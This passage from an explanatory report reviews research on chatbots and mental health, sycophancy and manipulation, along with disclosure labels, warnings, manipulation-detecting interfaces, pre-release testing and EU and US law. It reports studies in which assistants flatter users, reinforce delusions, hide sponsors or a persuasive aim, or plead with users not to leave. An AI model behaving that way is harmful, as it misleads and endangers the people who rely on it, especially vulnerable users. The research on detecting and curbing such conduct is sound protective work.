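OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so:

800,000,000 × 0.07% = 560,000 people a week

OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the figures considerably, and that its system wrongly flags some people. The estimate also doesn't distinguish people who became ill while using ChatGPT from people who were already ill. To know whether 0.07% is high, one would need the rate of the same signs among similar people who don't use chatbots.

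Estimates from medical records are smaller. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a search of the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 28 patients with psychosis that they linked to chatbot use, or about 1 in 7,700. Most of the 215,712 patients weren't being treated for psychosis, so the share among people with psychosis must be higher.

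Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search, led by Østergaard, of nearly 54,000 Danish patients' records. It found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their condition worse. According to PsyPost, the most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 cases. Some other patients used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as making sense of their symptoms. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what clinicians had written down.

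Others think the alarm is exaggerated. Harvard University (2026) reports that the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients with "AI psychosis" after reading the news, but it never came. His experience is largely compatible with the Vanderbilt cases, which amount to about one every six weeks at a large medical centre, too few for any single doctor to see a wave. Half a million people worldwide could show signs of psychosis in their chats even if most clinics saw very few of them.

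### Does AI cause the illness, worsen it or accompany it?

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who co-wrote the report on the 26-year-old woman, dislikes the term "AI psychosis" because it implies that AI is the cause. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares heavy chatbot use to the frequent showers that a patient with bipolar disorder takes during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it.

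| Possible role of the chatbot | Evidence for it | Weakness of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It causes illness in someone who would have stayed well | Østergaard's patient had no personal or family history of mental illness | A first manic episode often comes in a person's twenties, sometimes without warning |
| It makes an illness worse, or brings it on earlier | Researchers judged that AI had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the Vanderbilt cases | They relied on doctors' notes and couldn't know how the illness would have developed otherwise |
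| It accompanies an illness | Some people talk much more when they are manic, to chatbots as to anyone else | This doesn't rule out that the chatbot's replies then make things worse |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose episode began with drugs. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

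Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 61% were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of a group who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. The researchers seldom judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms, so this difference may not mean that chatbots make healthy people ill. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis turn to chatbots because they are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers". They may also use chatbots more because they are younger than other patients.

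The timing of the cases is also hard to interpret. The researchers note that 24 of the 28 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But in the same period, many more people started using chatbots, and doctors became more likely to ask about them.

The strongest case is that chatbots aggravate psychosis in people who are already vulnerable. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability combines with the model's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. The randomized experiments on personal conflicts support part of this, because they found that sycophantic AI made people more convinced of their own views. But those people weren't ill, and a firmer view of a quarrel is very different from a delusion. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use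 language models, concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure. Østergaard believes his patient's case supports the idea that it can. They may disagree less than it seems, since a person can have a vulnerability that no doctor or relative has noticed.

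Dated chat logs could help settle the matter because they can show whether an odd belief first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether heavy use began before the first symptoms. Sarma and colleagues are inviting patients to share their logs for comparison with medical records.

### Harm without a manipulator

One of Sarma's colleagues treats a woman who worries a lot about her health. When the woman describes an ache to ChatGPT, it tells her that the ache sounds normal and lists the symptoms that should make her call a doctor. This is a good answer, but she asks the same question 20 times a day. A friend would notice the pattern by the third or fourth time, whereas ChatGPT gives her the same answer each time, which may be feeding her anxiety.

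The harm in this case comes from repetition, which nobody would notice by checking the replies one at a time. Nothing the chatbot writes is false. Nobody wants to mislead her, and the chatbot has no hidden aim, unlike the assistants that researchers instructed to steer people towards bad choices.

Users also ask for much of what harms them. Anthropic says the people in its study "are not being passively manipulated". They asked Claude "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the answer with little pushback. This account benefits Anthropic by shifting some of the responsibility onto its customers, but the data support it. Users asked for a verdict in nearly all the conversations where Claude could have distorted their value judgements.

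Sycophancy can still count as deception under the functional definition given at the start, which doesn't require an intention to mislead. Asking for an opinion is also different from asking for agreement, and the man who asks whether his girlfriend is manipulating him presumably wants to know. If she had complained to the same assistant that evening that he sulks whenever she has to work late, it might well have told her that he was the manipulative one. He probably wouldn't have sent the message if he had known that the answer could change depending on which of them asked.

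## What helps people keep an accurate picture of the AI they use?

Someone who knew that an AI assistant tends to side with whoever is asking would put less weight on its opinion of their girlfriend. Many proposals for protecting users would give them this kind of knowledge through labels, warnings or software that monitors the conversation. Others would change the AI system so that users have less to be wrong about. Giving users information works only if it corrects a mistaken belief they hold. This may be why the most common measure of this kind, telling people that they are dealing with an AI, has had so little effect.

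### Knowing the source and knowing the aim

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who the author was. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

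Labels affect how people rate a text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or their source as less competent, when they thought an AI had written them. But Gallegos and colleagues measured whether a text changed people's minds, and such ratings are a poor guide to that.

Learning that a machine wrote down a fact about student athletes gives readers little reason to discount it, because the fact is equally true whoever writes it. Learning that the author was instructed to argue for one side gives readers more reason for doubt, because it suggests that the author left out facts favouring the other side. Similarly, someone choosing a backup drive may know that the assistant is an AI but not that a manufacturer is paying for its advice.

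*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both kinds of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults. They all talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

| What participants saw | Average change towards the chatbot's position |
| --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
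| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

In all three groups, 98 to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. So hardly anyone needed the label to know this, but the instructions gave people new information.

The study had no group that chatted about something neutral, so some of each change in views may not be due to persuasion. If views would have moved by 2 points anyway, disclosing the instructions cut persuasion by more than half, from 10.6 points to 4.3. The disclosure also revealed several things at once, including the order to conceal the aim, and that order alone might make people suspicious. A campaign that gives such an order is unlikely to publish it voluntarily, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

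### When warnings work

A warning may help even if it doesn't reveal a particular system's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that usually argued against their view. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), without detectably lowering their trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference, perhaps because this becomes obvious once the model starts arguing.

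The 48% figure depends on the averaging method. The researchers calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then combined the percentages. When they combined the reductions in points instead, the average was 2.1 points. People who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so by that measure the warnings removed only about a quarter of the change. There is good evidence that the warnings helped, but "by half" may overstate the effect.

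Warnings have been less effective against advertising. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports experiments in which 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a real book, using either a search page or a chat assistant. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Of those who used the search page, 22% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those whose assistant had instructions to promote sponsored books. When the researchers added "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the assistant would promote some products, 56% still chose a sponsored book, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

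Participants may have ignored the labels because following the assistant did them little harm. The sponsored books were as good as the others on average, so a reader who wanted a thriller had no strong reason to refuse a sponsored one. Labels might work better if the sponsored products were worse. But participants may also not have fully taken in the labels. When the researchers explained the experiment afterwards, the share of people who preferred their book to a $1 bonus fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell as much among those who had seen the labels as among those who hadn't.

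A label also did little to reduce the effect of sycophancy in the experiment on personal conflicts described earlier. People who know that a chatbot is arguing for denser housing can discount its arguments, but to correct for sycophancy they have to discount arguments for their own side, which most people are reluctant to do.

### Pointing out tactics during a conversation

An advance warning doesn't show a user which replies to distrust. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when software detects a dark pattern, such as flattery or favouring a brand. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with an assistant that used such tactics at set points.

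People without the dog chose the option the assistant was pushing 72% of the time, compared with 54% for people who got alerts they could dismiss. In the first group, 15 of 30 people picked a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings, compared with 4 of 30 in the second.

A briefing before the conversation reduced the rate to about 60%, and alerts that required a written answer reduced it to 63%. Neither rate was clearly different from the rate with no dog, but the groups were too small to show that these methods don't work.

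The alerts improved people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who received alerts didn't report noticing more manipulation than other participants. For the sponsored books, labels roughly doubled people's scores for identifying which books the assistant had promoted, from 18% to 35%, but barely changed what they chose. A remedy can therefore protect people's decisions without giving them a more accurate picture of the AI, and the reverse is also possible.

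*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, reports a larger effect. In this experiment, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a subject such as managing money. The AI had a hidden aim that was bad for them, such as pushing them towards risky investments. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM, which worked as follows:

1. After the AI's third reply, a notice stated that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure it had just used (emotional, cognitive or social).
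2. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that contained a manipulative tactic.
3. Opening a tagged reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.
4. A summary showed how much of the conversation had been manipulative.

People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3 points:

(15.3 − 3.3) ÷ 15.3 ≈ 78% less

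DISARM users also had a more accurate picture of whose interests the AI served. They rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

DISARM could read the tactics the AI planned before writing each reply, which a real product would usually be unable to do. When a language model looked for tactics in the text alone, its agreement with human annotators was close to chance, though the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The watchdog also used only the text, and it raised about four alerts per person on replies that weren't supposed to contain any tactic.

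It's also unclear how much the tags and explanations added. DISARM's first notice was a warning about manipulation, and plain warnings had a substantial effect in the political experiments. A fairer comparison would give one group only the notice. The study lasted only one session, and people who see the tags every day may start to ignore them.

### Changing the system

Making a model less relationship-seeking, unlike warning users, doesn't rely on them to resist its influence. In the month-long trial described earlier, this change weakened false beliefs about what the AI remembered without making the AI seem less helpful. But people found the colder versions less engaging at first, so a company that makes its model colder may lose customers to one that doesn't.

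Training against sycophancy would correct a different mistake, that of treating an AI's agreement as evidence. Developers would have to change what training rewards, because rewarding users' approval is part of what makes models sycophantic. They could, for example, describe the same quarrel from each partner's side and penalise a model that always sides with the person typing. The experiments on personal conflicts suggest this would help, since people who talked to a less sycophantic model were more willing to repair the relationship.

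Developers can also limit what a model may say to persuade someone. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments about conspiracy theories. That removed most of the harm, but when the model still argued for a theory, it was 64% as persuasive as usual. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief rose by about 5 points. Fact-checking an AI's claims can remove invented evidence, but it doesn't prevent the AI from selecting true facts in a misleading way.

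An operator who wants to mislead people would leave out an instruction to be accurate, so this protection is stronger if it comes from the model's training. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories without such an instruction, so a model can have this protection by default.

### Testing before release

Some developers now check models for manipulative ability before releasing them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the severe risks covered by its safety framework. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. For manipulation, the company is concerned that someone could misuse a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm. It tests a new model before its first external release and sets a lower alert threshold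 to give itself time to respond before a model reaches the critical level.

Google DeepMind can still release a model that reaches the critical level if the company judges that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Among other things, it considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, because releasing one more would then add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, but if every developer used it, each could justify its own release by pointing to the others.

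Google DeepMind (2026) describes the manipulation level as exploratory, and manipulation is still hard to measure. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which supplied results for Gemini 3 Pro's safety report, suggest that a company has to test models on people as well as count manipulative tactics. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

Google DeepMind's threshold is for large-scale misuse, such as a government using a model to manipulate voters. It isn't designed for a companion app that delays users when they say goodbye, or for an assistant that tells each partner in a quarrel that the other is to blame.

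### What the law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article separately bans exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

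California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires similar reminders for users of all ages.

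| Conduct | Article 5 | Article 50 | SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A storage assistant invents a deadline | Only if significant harm is likely | No | No, because it excludes customer service bots |
| AI accounts pose as people on a forum | Only if significant harm is likely | Probably | No |
| A companion app begs a user not to leave | Unlikely for a short delay | No, if the user knows it is an AI | No |
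| An assistant hides a sponsor | Only if significant harm is likely | No | No |
| A chatbot reinforces a delusion | Unclear, because nobody may have intended it | No | Only if suicide or self-harm is involved |
| A companion chatbot encourages suicide | Possibly | No | Yes |
| A campaign's chatbot hides its aim | Unlikely | It must disclose that it is an AI, but not its aim | No |

(These are readings of the legal texts, and a court might read them differently.)

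Older consumer law fills some of the gaps. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans sellers from rushing customers by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a short time, which is what the storage assistant does. The directive also generally treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading, so it could apply to the hidden sponsor.

The gap is larger in politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the EU rules requiring political adverts to name their sponsor don't cover chatbots. A campaign could comply with Article 50 by displaying the kind of label that made no difference in their experiment.

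An early draft of SB 243 would also have restricted features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that restriction before the bill passed. A companion app can therefore identify itself as an AI and still send users messages pleading with them to stay.

### Protection or paternalism?

Some people want an AI to influence them. El-Sayed and colleagues note that persuasive techniques are in demand in coaching and weight management, where customers willingly accept the pressure. Others enjoy a companion that says it missed them, even though they know it is software. Making every assistant neutral and cold would override these choices, and constant warnings could stop AI from talking people out of dangerous beliefs.

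Warning people about AI persuasion may also make them resist persuasion that would benefit them, and there is some evidence for this concern. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the instructions given to a campaign's chatbot, participants found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. An honest vaccination campaign might face the same reaction. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning makes people resist beneficial persuasion.

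The objection has less force against disclosure, because people who know an AI's aim can still follow its advice. Someone who signs up for a weight-loss coach already knows what it is for, so disclosure would change little. But a warning can also make people distrust sound evidence. Suppose that a warning halved all persuasion about conspiracy theories. Based on the results for GPT-4o, the effects would be:

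| | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Warning that halves both (hypothetical) | +6.0 | −6.5 |
| Instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The accuracy instruction does better in both columns because it weakens persuasion towards false conclusions much more than persuasion towards true ones. Where developers can build in this kind of protection, it seems better than making users more suspicious of everything.

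Taking away products that adults have chosen is harder to justify. The people in China whose AI companions disappeared in July 2026 lost something they valued, whether or not they misunderstood what it was. A milder policy would make the less relationship-seeking version the default and let adults choose a warmer one.

Banning some tactics can still respect people's choices. When an AI companion replied manipulatively to a goodbye, most of the people who stayed repeated that they wanted to leave. A rule against such replies would help them leave, as they had already decided to do.
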